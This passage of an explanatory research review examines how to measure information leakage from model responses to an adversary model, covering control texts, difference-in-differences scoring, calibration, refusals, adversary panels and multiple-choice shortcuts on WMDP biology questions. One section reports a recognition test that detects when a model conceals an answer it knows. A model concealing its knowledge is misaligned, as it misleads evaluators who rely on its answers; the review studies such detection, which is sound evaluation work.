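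Liang and colleagues explain that the model already gave the right answer a high probability and that the other dates in the documents lowered it. This is plausible, but they do not report a test with 1887 removed. The documents also contained "1889" twice, so copying should have made the right answer more probable. Another possible cause is that the model's summary gave the answer in a full sentence. If that made the model more likely to begin its answer with "The Eiffel Tower", the bare year would have become less probable.

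True information can also mislead a perfectly rational reader. If a response correctly mentions that New Zealand grows many Granny Smith apples, a reader with no other information might reasonably think the variety is more likely to have originated in New Zealand and less likely to have originated in New South Wales. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a particular search result can increase uncertainty about the answer, although a search cannot increase it in expectation.

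Language models can also fail to use good evidence. Xiao and colleagues gave nine models passages containing evidence for the right answer. The share of questions on which a model consistently favored that answer rose overall. But in some cases, including the Gemma models on a set of Google search questions, the passages made random guessing more common, probably because of their length. A low after score may therefore mean that the adversary model failed to use the information in the text, and a more capable reader might still learn the answer.

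About 27% of the searches in IG-Search had a gain below −0.5 nats per token, so negative gains are too common to ignore. IG-Search reduced negative gains to a tenth of their size during training, because the model learned to search less when they were left at full size. Leakage evaluators should not copy this adjustment, since it would raise the average score.

When the adversary model already assigns the correct answer a high probability, a document can't raise it much. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a log-probability of −0.28 with random documents and −0.15 with a document that stated the answer, a gain of 0.13 nats out of a possible 0.28. The small gain correctly measures how little the document added for this model, but the same document could still be useful to someone who didn't know the answer.

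*Search-G1* (2026) estimates separately whether a model can answer without searching and whether its answer depends on what it retrieved, because a model that is confident after a search may have already known the answer. In a leakage test, the before score helps answer the first question. Evaluators can also repeat the test with an adversary model that lacks the relevant knowledge, such as one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data.

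### Comparing each step with the previous one

Several related methods use no control text and instead compare the answer's likelihood just before and after each search. *CIGPO* (2026) takes the difference in log-probability, while *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference in length-normalized probability. This approach is simple, and the differences add up to the total change. However, the effect of any other change in the prompt between the two steps is counted as part of the gain.

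A second calculation for the Wundt question, in which the model searched twice, shows how large this error can be. The log-probability per token was −2.07 after the first search and −0.41 after the second, so a step-by-step comparison attributes 1.66 nats to the second search. But when Liang and colleagues replaced only the second search's documents and summary with random ones, the log-probability was −1.15. The real documents and summary therefore account for 0.74 nats. The other 0.92 came with the model's note that it needed to find Wilhelm Wundt's father, the search query, and text about unrelated questions. In this one example, the step-by-step figure is more than twice the controlled one.

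*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem by scoring the answer with only the question and the documents in the prompt. If the prompt also included the model's reasoning, the model could raise the answer's likelihood by hinting at possible answers there, even if the search found nothing. The same could happen in a leakage test if the after prompt included the adversary model's notes. Evaluators should leave the notes out or include notes of the same kind in the control.

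The evidence linking step-by-step gains to success is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found much larger cumulative gains in searches that ended in a correct answer. However, their definition of cumulative gain includes the answer's initial score, so some of the difference may come from questions the model could already answer.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, use a control that replaces a user's reply with the words "No information found." They report that other placeholders work about as well. A placeholder has two problems when measuring leakage. Its length does not match that of the real reply, and a statement that nothing was found could affect the model. *InfoPO* also scores the agent's actual next action instead of a known answer, so a misleading reply can score as highly as a helpful one.

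*CIGPO* keeps the scoring model frozen so that changes in the model during training don't alter the score. Leakage evaluators likewise need to score every context with one fixed version of the adversary model.

### Controls for a leakage test

No single control removes all these effects, so evaluators need several. In the apple example, suppose the response about Eastwood also names its state, so the prompt contains the words "New South Wales". Evaluators could use the following controls.

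| Control | Example | Effect it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated responses of equal length | Replies about tides | Length, format and the presence of any reply |
| On-topic responses without the needed fact | Replies about grafting apple trees | Topic and general vocabulary |
| On-topic responses with the answer's words in a false claim | A reply claiming that the Bramley apple came from New South Wales | Copying of the answer's words |
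| The same contexts scored against a wrong answer | "Tasmania" | Gains shared by similar answers |

The control responses should come from the same queried model, so that their style matches. If the adversary model extracts the relevant parts of real responses, it should process the controls in the same way. Using several texts of each kind also helps, because any one may have an unexpected effect.

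A subject expert has to check that the on-topic responses do not contain the needed fact, either directly or in pieces that a reader could combine. This control can also remove real leakage if the topic is itself part of the secret, for example because the adversary did not know which field the answer belonged to. In that case, evaluators should count the gain from the topic as leakage.

The false claim should use the answer's words as often as the real responses do and in similar positions, since words near the end of a prompt tend to influence models more. It should also be about something other than the question. For example, a claim that the Granny Smith did not come from New South Wales would give false information about the answer, so the control would measure more than copying.

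Even a well-designed false claim may overcorrect, because Niu and colleagues found that false statements raise the probability of the words they contain more than true statements do. A true but irrelevant sentence, such as "Dubbo is a city in New South Wales", gives a second estimate of the effect of added text. If the real responses never use the answer's words, this control would subtract an effect that never occurred.

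With an open-weight adversary model, evaluators can also try to reduce copying directly. Liu and Chu disabled 2% to 4% of the attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens. This reduced the average gain per token for a copied sentence from 2.02 to 1.11, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01. Because disabling the selected heads removes only about half of the effect and might also make the adversary model worse at using real information, it is better as an additional check than as a replacement for control texts.

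### A difference-in-differences calculation

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy by comparing the change in a group it affected with the change in a similar group it did not. This is called difference-in-differences. In a leakage test, the right answer takes the place of the affected group and a wrong answer takes the place of the other:

ln [P(right | responses) / P(right | control)] − ln [P(wrong | responses) / P(wrong | control)]

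The following table uses invented probabilities for illustration. The two for "New South Wales" with the question alone and with the real responses come from the original apple example. Each change is the log of the ratio of a row's probability to that of the row above, in nats.

| Context | New South Wales | Change | Tasmania | Change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.18 | | 0.06 | | |
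| Unrelated responses | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0 |
| On-topic, without the fact | 0.24 | +0.47 | 0.08 | +0.47 | 0 |
| On-topic, with the false claim | 0.36 | +0.41 | 0.08 | 0 | +0.41 |
| Real responses | 0.684 | +0.64 | 0.09 | +0.12 | +0.52 |

The four changes for "New South Wales" add up to the original log ratio of 1.335 nats. Unrelated text makes both answers less likely, and on-topic text makes both more likely, by the same factor, so neither affects the difference. The false claim makes only "New South Wales" more likely, because only that answer's words appear in it. Comparing against a wrong answer alone would not have removed this effect.

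The full calculation in the last row gives 0.52 nats, which means the real responses raise the odds of New South Wales against Tasmania by a factor of about 1.7 compared with the false-claim control. Without any control, the right answer appeared to become 3.8 times as likely. If evaluators suspect that the false-claim control overcorrects for copying, they can also report the result against the on-topic control, which is 0.93 nats.

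The calculation assumes that length, format and topic affect the right and wrong answers equally. This assumption can fail if one answer is much more common in ordinary text or already has a probability close to one. Because Tasmania is also in Australia, using it as the wrong answer subtracts any gain from learning that the apple is Australian. With "New Zealand" as the wrong answer, that gain would count as leakage. Evaluators should decide in advance whether the country is part of the secret.

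Controls also help evaluators who report IIL. Measured against the question alone, the real responses have an IIL of 0.684 × 1.335, or 0.91 nats. But the false-claim control, which contains no information about where the Granny Smith came from, has an IIL of 0.36 × ln 2, or 0.25 nats. No published leakage study appears to have used all these controls together, so it is unknown how much of the IIL reported so far would also appear with uninformative responses.

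## Whether the probability is anyone's belief

Glukhov and colleagues call the probability that the adversary model assigns to the right option its "belief". Controls can show that information in the responses raised this probability, but not that the probability measures belief. An adversary model can assign "New South Wales" a probability of 0.3 without being 30% sure of anything, and a person who read the same responses might be far more or less than 30% sure of that answer.

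### Three readings of a score of 0.3

The 0.3 could be how often the model would write "New South Wales", how confident the model is that the apple came from there, or how confident a human adversary would be of that. Calibration means something different in each case.

| What the 0.3 describes | What calibration requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model writes the answer | The answer appears in 30% of samples | Sample many times and count |
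| The model's confidence that the answer is true | Of all the answers scored at 0.3, 30% are true | Score right and wrong answers to many questions |
| A person's confidence | Similar people who read the same text are 30% confident on average | Ask them |

The score matches how often the model writes the answer by construction, provided the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Many systems alter those probabilities, and a system that always picks the most probable next token may never write an answer with a score of 0.3.

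Testing whether a model's probabilities reflect confidence that an answer is true requires wrong answers as well as right ones. Leakage evaluators mostly score reference answers, which are all true, so their data can't show whether a probability of 0.3 is too high or too low. Multiple-choice questions include wrong answers, but a model can be well calibrated on them without knowing the answers. For example, a model that gives each of four letters 0.25 on every question is perfectly calibrated if each letter is correct equally often.

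How often a sensible respondent gives an answer can differ from how confident they are in it. Someone who is 60% sure of New South Wales and is asked to name the most likely place will name it every time. A model that does the same will give that answer a probability near one, which follows the instruction but is far too high as a degree of belief.

Evaluators can use harmless subjects to test whether the model's probability for an answer matches people's confidence in it. They first have to decide whether they want to predict how sure an adversary feels or how often the adversary is right. These may differ, because people are often miscalibrated.

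### Evidence on models' confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, using the probability of "True" as the confidence score. This score was also informative, and it improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts. It depends less on how many other ways the answer could be worded, because the model is judging whether the answer is true. But the model is shown the answer, so the score measures whether the model accepts an answer that a real adversary would still have to find.

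A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report showed that the pretrained model's option probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions. Post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) made the match much worse. This matters for the main leakage experiment because all three of its adversary models were instruction-tuned.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) extends the GPT-4 test to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from five providers. The reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and the study uses the probability of the final letter as their confidence. That probability depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose six of ten attempts end in B and four in C, each with a final-letter probability of 0.99. Any single attempt makes the model look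 almost certain, although it would choose B only about 60% of the time. Evaluators who let an adversary model reason should therefore average the answer's probability over several attempts.

Reasoning can also affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) counts answers that share a meaning as one answer, and tests models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. On mathematics problems, both base and instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. The paper's explanation is that calibration depends on whether the model's distribution over meanings is already settled when it starts to write.

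Some of this error was underconfidence. The most common answer was almost always right but had well under 100% of the probability. So evaluators can't assume that an uncorrected score overstates leakage. An adversary model that answers immediately may be better calibrated but worse at combining facts from several responses.

Some researchers look for confidence inside the model instead. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to sort statements into true, false and neither. The probes output raw scores, which the researchers convert to probabilities using a calibration fitted separately for each probe. This approach avoids equating writing an answer with believing it, but the probabilities still depend on the calibration.

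### Comparison with a computed posterior

Checking answers against the truth shows whether a model is right as often as its probabilities imply, but not whether it drew the right conclusion from the evidence it had. To check that, researchers need the posterior, which is the probability each answer should have given the evidence.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) made this comparison with invented financial scenarios. Each scenario gave five pieces of evidence about a market, and the language model had to choose a code for one of three conditions: favorable, weakening or severely stressed. A statistical model fixed in advance supplied the exact posterior. Dixon tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on 520 scenarios, using 240 to fit a conversion from the language model's probabilities to the posterior and 100 others for the final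 test.

The measure of error was Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and at most 0.693 nats. The averages on the test scenarios are in Dixon's companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026).

| | Raw divergence | After calibration | Most probable state correct, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
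| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.190 | 0.039 | 65.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.151 | 0.037 | 72.0% | 79.8% |

The companion paper also reports a larger fall for GPT-4.1-mini, from 0.521 to 0.022, but it comes from a single test scenario. In that scenario, earnings were strong, credit was easy to obtain and activity was expanding, but volatility was high. The model gave "weakening" a probability of 0.974 and "favorable" 0.026, while the posterior for "favorable" was 0.941. Calibration raised the model's probability for "favorable" to 0.805.

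The raw probabilities were also a poor guide to how much uncertainty the evidence left. The correlation between their entropy and that of the true posterior was about −0.001 before calibration and 0.742 after. Leakage studies that use an adversary model's entropy to decide which questions it already knows may therefore get some of them wrong.

The experiment probably exaggerates how badly the models reasoned. In the examples Dixon prints, the prompt gives the starting probabilities and describes each condition in words, but omits the numerical likelihoods used to calculate the posterior, so a careful person might also have reached a different answer. The prompt asks for exactly one code, which may encourage a model to put nearly all its probability on its first choice. The experiment also tested only two small, older models on one artificial task.

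Calibration also can't restore information that the raw probabilities have lost. The conversion uses only those probabilities and the prompt's format, so if two scenarios with different evidence both produce 0.97 for "weakening", both get the same calibrated value. A leakage evaluator who recalibrates a score near zero or one faces the same limit.

### What miscalibration does to a leakage score

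Suppose a question has two options and the responses raise the adversary model's probability for the right one from 0.10 to 0.90. IIL is then 1.98 nats. If the model is overconfident and its log-odds should be half as large, the odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3 and those of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The corrected probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and IIL falls to 0.82 nats. Accuracy and the wrong-to-right rate do not change, because in both cases the wrong answer is more probable before the responses and the right one is more probable after.

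Temperature scaling makes this kind of correction with a single number, the temperature T:

corrected P(option) = P(option)^(1/T) / sum of P(each option)^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With two options, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T, so the example uses T = 2. Evaluators choose the temperature that gives the right answers the lowest average surprisal on a separate set of questions.

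Adjusting the temperature could change a real score substantially. In the successful biology case from the leakage experiment, the probability of the correct letter rose from 0.10 to 0.985, for an IIL of 2.25 if the unit is nats. If the temperature is set to 2 and the probability not reported for particular letters is split evenly among them, those two probabilities become 0.20 and 0.82, and IIL falls to about 1.17. This is not a correction of the result, because the right temperature for that model is unknown.

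Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options, so it could not have repaired the market scenario, where the model preferred the wrong condition. Dixon's conversion could have, because it also shifts the log-odds and so can correct a tendency to favor one answer. It needs more data to fit, but perhaps not much more. For GPT-4.1-mini, average divergence was 0.045 with 30 calibration scenarios and 0.039 with 240, although all of them had the same narrow format.

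A leakage score depends on two probabilities, so the model has to be well calibrated both before and after the responses are added. A model that is well calibrated on the question alone may still give too much weight to any text in its prompt. Another may be overconfident in its wrong answers until the responses are added. The table shows how the two-option example changes when only one of the two probabilities needs correcting.

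| Scores that need correction | Before | After | Log ratio | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| After only | 0.10 | 0.75 | 2.01 | 1.51 |
| Before only | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.82 |

Evaluators can check the model's calibration by asking it harmless questions, once alone and once with responses attached. Some of those responses should be incomplete, irrelevant or wrong. If they all state the right answer, a model that assigns high probability to any answer it is shown will appear well calibrated, and the error will matter only when real responses are less helpful.

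Written-out answers are harder to recalibrate because applying a temperature to each token is different from applying it to whole answers. Suppose the first token "New" has a probability of 0.9 and leads to three equally likely answers, each with a probability of 0.30, while "Tasmania" has a probability of 0.1 and is a complete answer. Applying a temperature of 3 to each token lowers the three "New" answers to 0.225 each and raises "Tasmania" to 0.325, so the least likely answer becomes the most likely. It is safer to apply the temperature to the total probability of each answer in a fixed list of right and wrong answers, though the result is then a probability among the listed answers only.

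### Refusals and unclear questions

An adversary model with safety training may give much of its probability to a refusal. If r is the probability that it refuses,

P(answer) = (1 − r) × P(answer | no refusal)

A constant refusal rate cancels in the log ratio, though it still lowers IIL. The problem arises if the responses change that rate. Suppose the model learns nothing from an ordinary-looking set of responses, and when it answers, it is right half the time both before and after seeing them. If the responses lower its refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the score still rises from 0.05 to 0.40, which gives a log ratio of 2.08 nats and an IIL of 0.83.

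The score can also err in the opposite direction and miss a leak. If the responses raise the probability of the right answer among non-refusals from 0.2 to 0.8, but also raise the probability of refusal from 0.1 to 0.9, the score falls from 0.18 to 0.08, even though a human adversary would not share the model's reluctance to answer.

With multiple choice, evaluators can divide the right letter's probability by the total for all the listed letters, which removes the probability that went to refusals. This works badly when the total is small, because Dixon proves that errors in the measured probabilities can grow in inverse proportion to it. If those errors add up to 0.03, the summed error across the rescaled options is at most 0.075 when the listed answers hold 80% of the probability, but could be 0.30 when they hold only 20%. Evaluators should report the total before and after any intervention,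 since a large change is a sign that the model's willingness to answer has shifted. Using a base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, avoids most of the problem.

A model can also be unsure what the question means. "Where does the Granny Smith come from?" might refer to the first tree or to the apples in a shop. Responses about Maria Ann Smith would resolve the ambiguity and raise the score of "New South Wales", but the person who wrote the question always knew which was meant. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of added context by how much it reduces the entropy of a model's answers, whether the context clarifies the question or supplies a fact. The paper treats ambiguity as relative to the reader. For leakage, the simplest remedy is to write a clear question and include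 any necessary clarification in both prompts.

### Whether a model can represent a person

Even if the model were perfectly calibrated and never refused, its probability could be a poor estimate of a person's confidence, because the model may know more or less than that person. Either difference can hide a leak that would help the person.

The closest comparisons between model probabilities and people's responses concern ordinary language. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each with at least 100 human completions. They compared the share of people who gave each word with the word's probability under the Pythia models, a family of open base models. The correlation was 0.49 for the best model. Its probabilities were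 fairly close to the human shares for words that almost nobody or almost everybody chose, but it assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people chose.

An error of that kind would greatly understate leakage. If responses raised the share of people who give the right answer from 0.01 to 0.75, but raised the model's probability for that answer only from 0.01 to 0.25, IIL would be 3.24 nats for the people and 0.80 for the model. Larger models matched people better, but the largest one tested had only 2.8 billion parameters, and predicting an everyday word differs from answering a technical question.

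Fine-tuning might improve the match. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models often fail to produce outputs in the proportions a prompt asks for. Training 12 models on synthetic exercises in sampling from mathematical distributions brought their outputs closer to the requested proportions, and the gains carried over to natural language. But to make a model answer like a population of novices, evaluators would still need to know how often those novices give each answer.

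Representing one individual is even harder. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) collected the search histories of 316 adults, who also answered 36 four-option knowledge questions. For each person and question, they gave a fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model the five most relevant passages from the pages that person had visited. The prompt told the model to answer only from these passages or, if it could not, from the person's apparent interests.

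The model's top choice matched the participant's 31% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is a weak result, because participants were right 64% of the time, and a program that always gave the correct answer would therefore have matched 64% of their choices. The average surprisal of the answers people chose was 6.29 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.002. Assigning every option a probability of 0.25 would have given 1.39 nats. The model's predictions of whether a person would answer a question correctly were accurate only 54% of the time, while always predicting a correct answer would have been accurate 64% of the time.

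A model told to answer from someone else's knowledge can still use its own. Without the search histories, the same model answered 81% of the 12 published questions correctly, compared with 63% for the participants. On 24 unpublished questions, it scored 60% and the participants scored 65%. Wigbels and colleagues suspect that the published questions were in the model's training data. WMDP is also public, so its questions could be in an adversary model's training data too, which would raise the model's "before" scores above those of the person it represents.

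The study used one small model, and among the 95 people with the most text, its predictions of right and wrong answers improved as the history grew. The task was also harder than leakage evaluation, where evaluators can choose which responses the person has read and need only represent a type of adversary. Still, a prompt such as "answer as a novice would" is unlikely to be enough. Models trained on filtered data are better stand-ins for people who lack the relevant knowledge, and trials with people can test how good they are.

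### Using several adversary models

No single model represents every adversary, so evaluators have good reason to use a panel, perhaps with one model that lacks the field's basic knowledge, one with a student's background and one close to an expert. The theory behind IIL is similar. In Glukhov and colleagues' framework, a defense counts as safe only if it limits expected leakage for every starting belief in a given collection, including the one for which the responses reveal most. Adding starting beliefs to the collection protects against more adversaries, but it can only lower the paper's upper bound on how much harmless users can learn.

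The objection is that scores are hard to compare between models with different starting probabilities, as the large differences in the leakage experiment suggest. For example, the same responses might bring three adversary models to 0.90 from different starting probabilities.

| Before | After | Difference | IIL | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 4.05 | 891 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 27 |
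| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.25 |

The mean IIL of 1.77 describes none of the three models and would change if the panel had two experts instead of one. With two possible answers, evaluators could remove the effect of the starting point by taking the factor by which each model's odds rose and applying it to a common before score, if every model gave the responses equal weight as evidence. Here the factors range from 2.25 to 891, so the models differ in the weight they give the responses as well as in where they start.

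The objection is a good reason not to average scores across models, but relying on one model would let its starting point determine the result and hide the alternatives. Evaluators should choose the panel in advance, state what kind of person each model represents, and publish each model's scores before and after querying separately. When deciding whether to release a queried model, the highest credible score on the panel is more relevant than the mean. Evaluators should confirm that score on fresh questions, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. To compare two queried models or defenses, they should use the same adversary model and questions for both, then check whether the same one leaks less for every member of the panel.

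## From a higher likelihood to producing the answer

Suppose the responses raise the probability of a reference answer from one in a trillion to one in a million. The log ratio is 13.8 nats, about ten times the gain in the apple example. An adversary sampling from the model would still need about a million attempts on average to get the right answer, and would then have to pick it out from the others. A rise from 0.01 to 0.30 adds only 3.4 nats, but two attempts then give about an even chance of producing the answer.

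If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Jones and colleagues apply the same reasoning to many different queries, each with its own probability, and found that the combined chance can be high even when no single query has a high one. A tiny likelihood can therefore matter if the adversary can draw many samples. A computer can generate a million short answers, but checking them may not be feasible. At one minute each, the checks would take almost two years of continuous work.

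Four abilities are involved, and evaluators measure them in different ways.

| Ability | What it requires | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Picking the right answer from a list that contains it | Probability of the option letter |
| Ranking it first | Placing it above every other plausible answer | Scores for many candidates |
| Production | Writing it without having seen it | Likelihood of the written-out answer, or sampling |
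| Verification | Telling whether a candidate is right when the whole list may be wrong | Asking the model whether it is true, or testing it in the world |

### Answers a model recognizes but does not write

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. They measured how much a model's ability to recognize correct answers can differ from its ability to produce them. They put about 1,700 questions to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions were about whom a person was married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and each question has only one correct answer.

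Each model generated one answer by taking the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding) and another 1,000 by random sampling. A separate model judged whether each answer was correct. The samples did not include the reference answer for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it by hand.

They then ranked the candidates by four scores. Three used only the model's output probabilities: the candidate's likelihood, its length-normalized likelihood, and the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the candidate is correct. The fourth came from a probe that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a question and an answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each question with a right and a wrong answer. They did this to teach the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather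 than detect whether the model knew the subject.

The probe ranked answers better than the other three scores for all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage over the second-best score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The "True" score always came second, so even without access to a model's internal activity, a tester can learn more by asking the model to judge an answer than by measuring the probability that it writes that answer.

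For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. This share drops to 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the reference answer's likelihood was below 0.01.

On the Volvo B58 question, for example, the reference answer was "Volvo Buses". Gemma never wrote it in 1,000 attempts, and its likelihood was about zero. Its "True" score was 0.98, but the wrong answer "BMW Group" had the same score. Only the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, with a score of 0.465 against 0.080 for the next candidate.

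The study also compared ways of choosing a final answer. These are the averages for the three models.

| Choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest likelihood | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect judge of the samples | 44.3% |

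A perfect judge would be right about twice as often as someone who trusted the likelihoods, so an adversary who can test candidate answers needs much less from the model than one who can't. The rise from 23.7% to 32.0% occurred instead because the model could recognize some answers that it almost never produced.

So a low after score is weak evidence that nothing useful leaked. If the adversary can get candidates elsewhere, such as a list of Australian states, the responses only have to help them recognize the right one. A large log ratio can overstate the leakage, because the answer may still be far less probable than the wrong answers the model writes. But these results concern short facts stored in fairly small models. Nobody appears to have trained a probe to compare what a model recognizes before and after reading leaked responses.

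### Is the knowledge really hidden?

A probe can also look more accurate than a model's answers because the threshold between those answers is badly placed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines a model with 0.6 billion parameters that always answered "yes" when asked to judge validity. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was generally larger for valid items than for invalid ones, but the whole distribution was shifted 4.6 standard deviations toward "yes". Choosing a better threshold raised accuracy to 81% without a probe, and the paper concludes that the knowledge was not hidden.

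This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between a trained probe and a model's untrained yes-or-no answers, but it does not explain the 40% gap. Gekhman and colleagues ranked candidate answers to the same question, and a bias that raises every score equally does not change the ranking.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model may be able to produce apparently hidden facts in the right context. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually give the answer after reading the original passage up to that point. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it. Each fact connects two things, and each of those was the answer to two of the questions.

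GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Models were also worse at answering questions that reversed the order in the source, such as "Which band played its first gig at this club?" instead of "At which club did this band play its first gig?" But they were no worse at recognizing the right answer when the reversed questions were multiple-choice.

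The passage used in the encoding test does not contain the answer, but it can still prompt the model to produce it. The same effect could inflate leakage scores. For example, responses about orchards in nineteenth-century Australia might make an adversary model more likely to say where the Granny Smith came from. The log ratio would count the whole gain as leakage, although a person who had never learned the fact would still not know it after reading the responses. An on-topic control should remove some of this gain. Using an adversary model that was never trained on the fact would avoid the problem.

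Recognition tests can also help when an adversary model refuses to answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method that looks for a stronger reaction to a true detail than to plausible decoys. The test shows a model four candidate answers and uses the model's internal activity to determine which one it recognizes. In eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 for known answers and 0.28 to 0.40 for unknown ones, where chance is 0.25. Recognition stayed high when a model concealed an answer it knew, but fell to the level of an unknown answer after unlearning removed the knowledge.

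If a leakage test showed a rise in this kind of recognition but no rise in likelihood, that could mean the model had worked out the answer but would not write it. The test would still overstate what an adversary could do alone, because the list it gives the model includes the right answer.

### Shortcuts in multiple choice

Option letters have the same limitation, and a model can also score well on them by recognizing only how people write test questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, against 25% for random guessing. When they showed three larger models the options without the questions, accuracy was 54.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, 51.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 50.1% for OLMo 2 32B. Memorized test questions are unlikely to be the main cause, because Llama 3.3 did best and its reported training data ends before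 WMDP's release.

All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 32%. If their successes had been independent, the figure would have been about 14%, so the models were probably responding to the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues labeled the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. The table shows the accuracy of their own models, trained with and without data filtering.

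| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models answered about half of the shortcut questions correctly despite being trained on little of the relevant material. But removing those questions may also remove some evidence of genuine knowledge. If only one of four options is a true statement about biology, a model with knowledge of the subject can choose it without being given the question.

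Their full-answer alternative is a cloze test, which takes the option with the highest length-normalized log-likelihood as the model's choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without a visible list of options, such as those that include "all of the above". Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the adversary models in the main leakage experiment, scored 72.4% on all the WMDP biology questions, 64.6% on the robust ones and 46.3% on the cloze test. The three sets contain different questions, so the lower scores are not due to format alone.

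A cloze test is closer to producing an answer than choosing a letter is, but the evaluators still supply the wrong answers. A model can pass even if the right answer has a likelihood of one in a billion, as long as the three wrong answers are less likely. To measure whether a model would produce the right answer, evaluators need its likelihood as well as its rank.

Shortcuts could distort a leakage score in two ways. They raise the before score, which leaves less room for a gain, and the responses could make the shortcuts easier to use. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that the second effect is possible. They trained models on biology papers that another model had rewritten with false information, expecting this to suppress hazardous knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with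 the subject to exploit cues in the questions. Responses that contain the right vocabulary but no correct information might do the same.

### Likelihood as a predictor of accuracy

Even without shortcuts, the probability of the right option does not always determine whether the model will choose it. Suppose that probability is 0.30. The model is right if the wrong options have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrong if they have 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10. With four options whose probabilities sum to one, an option above 0.50 is always the most likely and an option below 0.25 never is. Between those limits, the choice depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options.

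*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Evaluators calculate accuracy by comparing the correct option's likelihood with the likelihoods of the other options, then marking the answer right or wrong. Each step weakened the relationship between performance and the computing power used in training. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of particular wrong options as well as the right one.

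The link can be even weaker for written answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to train two models of about 3 billion parameters, then measured the accuracy of their answers and the likelihood of the reference answers. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with short answers.

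| Training | Correct with greedy decoding | Log-likelihood per answer token |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17.1% | −4.21 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, without reasoning | 14.4% | −0.97 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 42.7% | −2.63 |
| Reward equal to the reference answer's probability | 44.2% | −1.97 |
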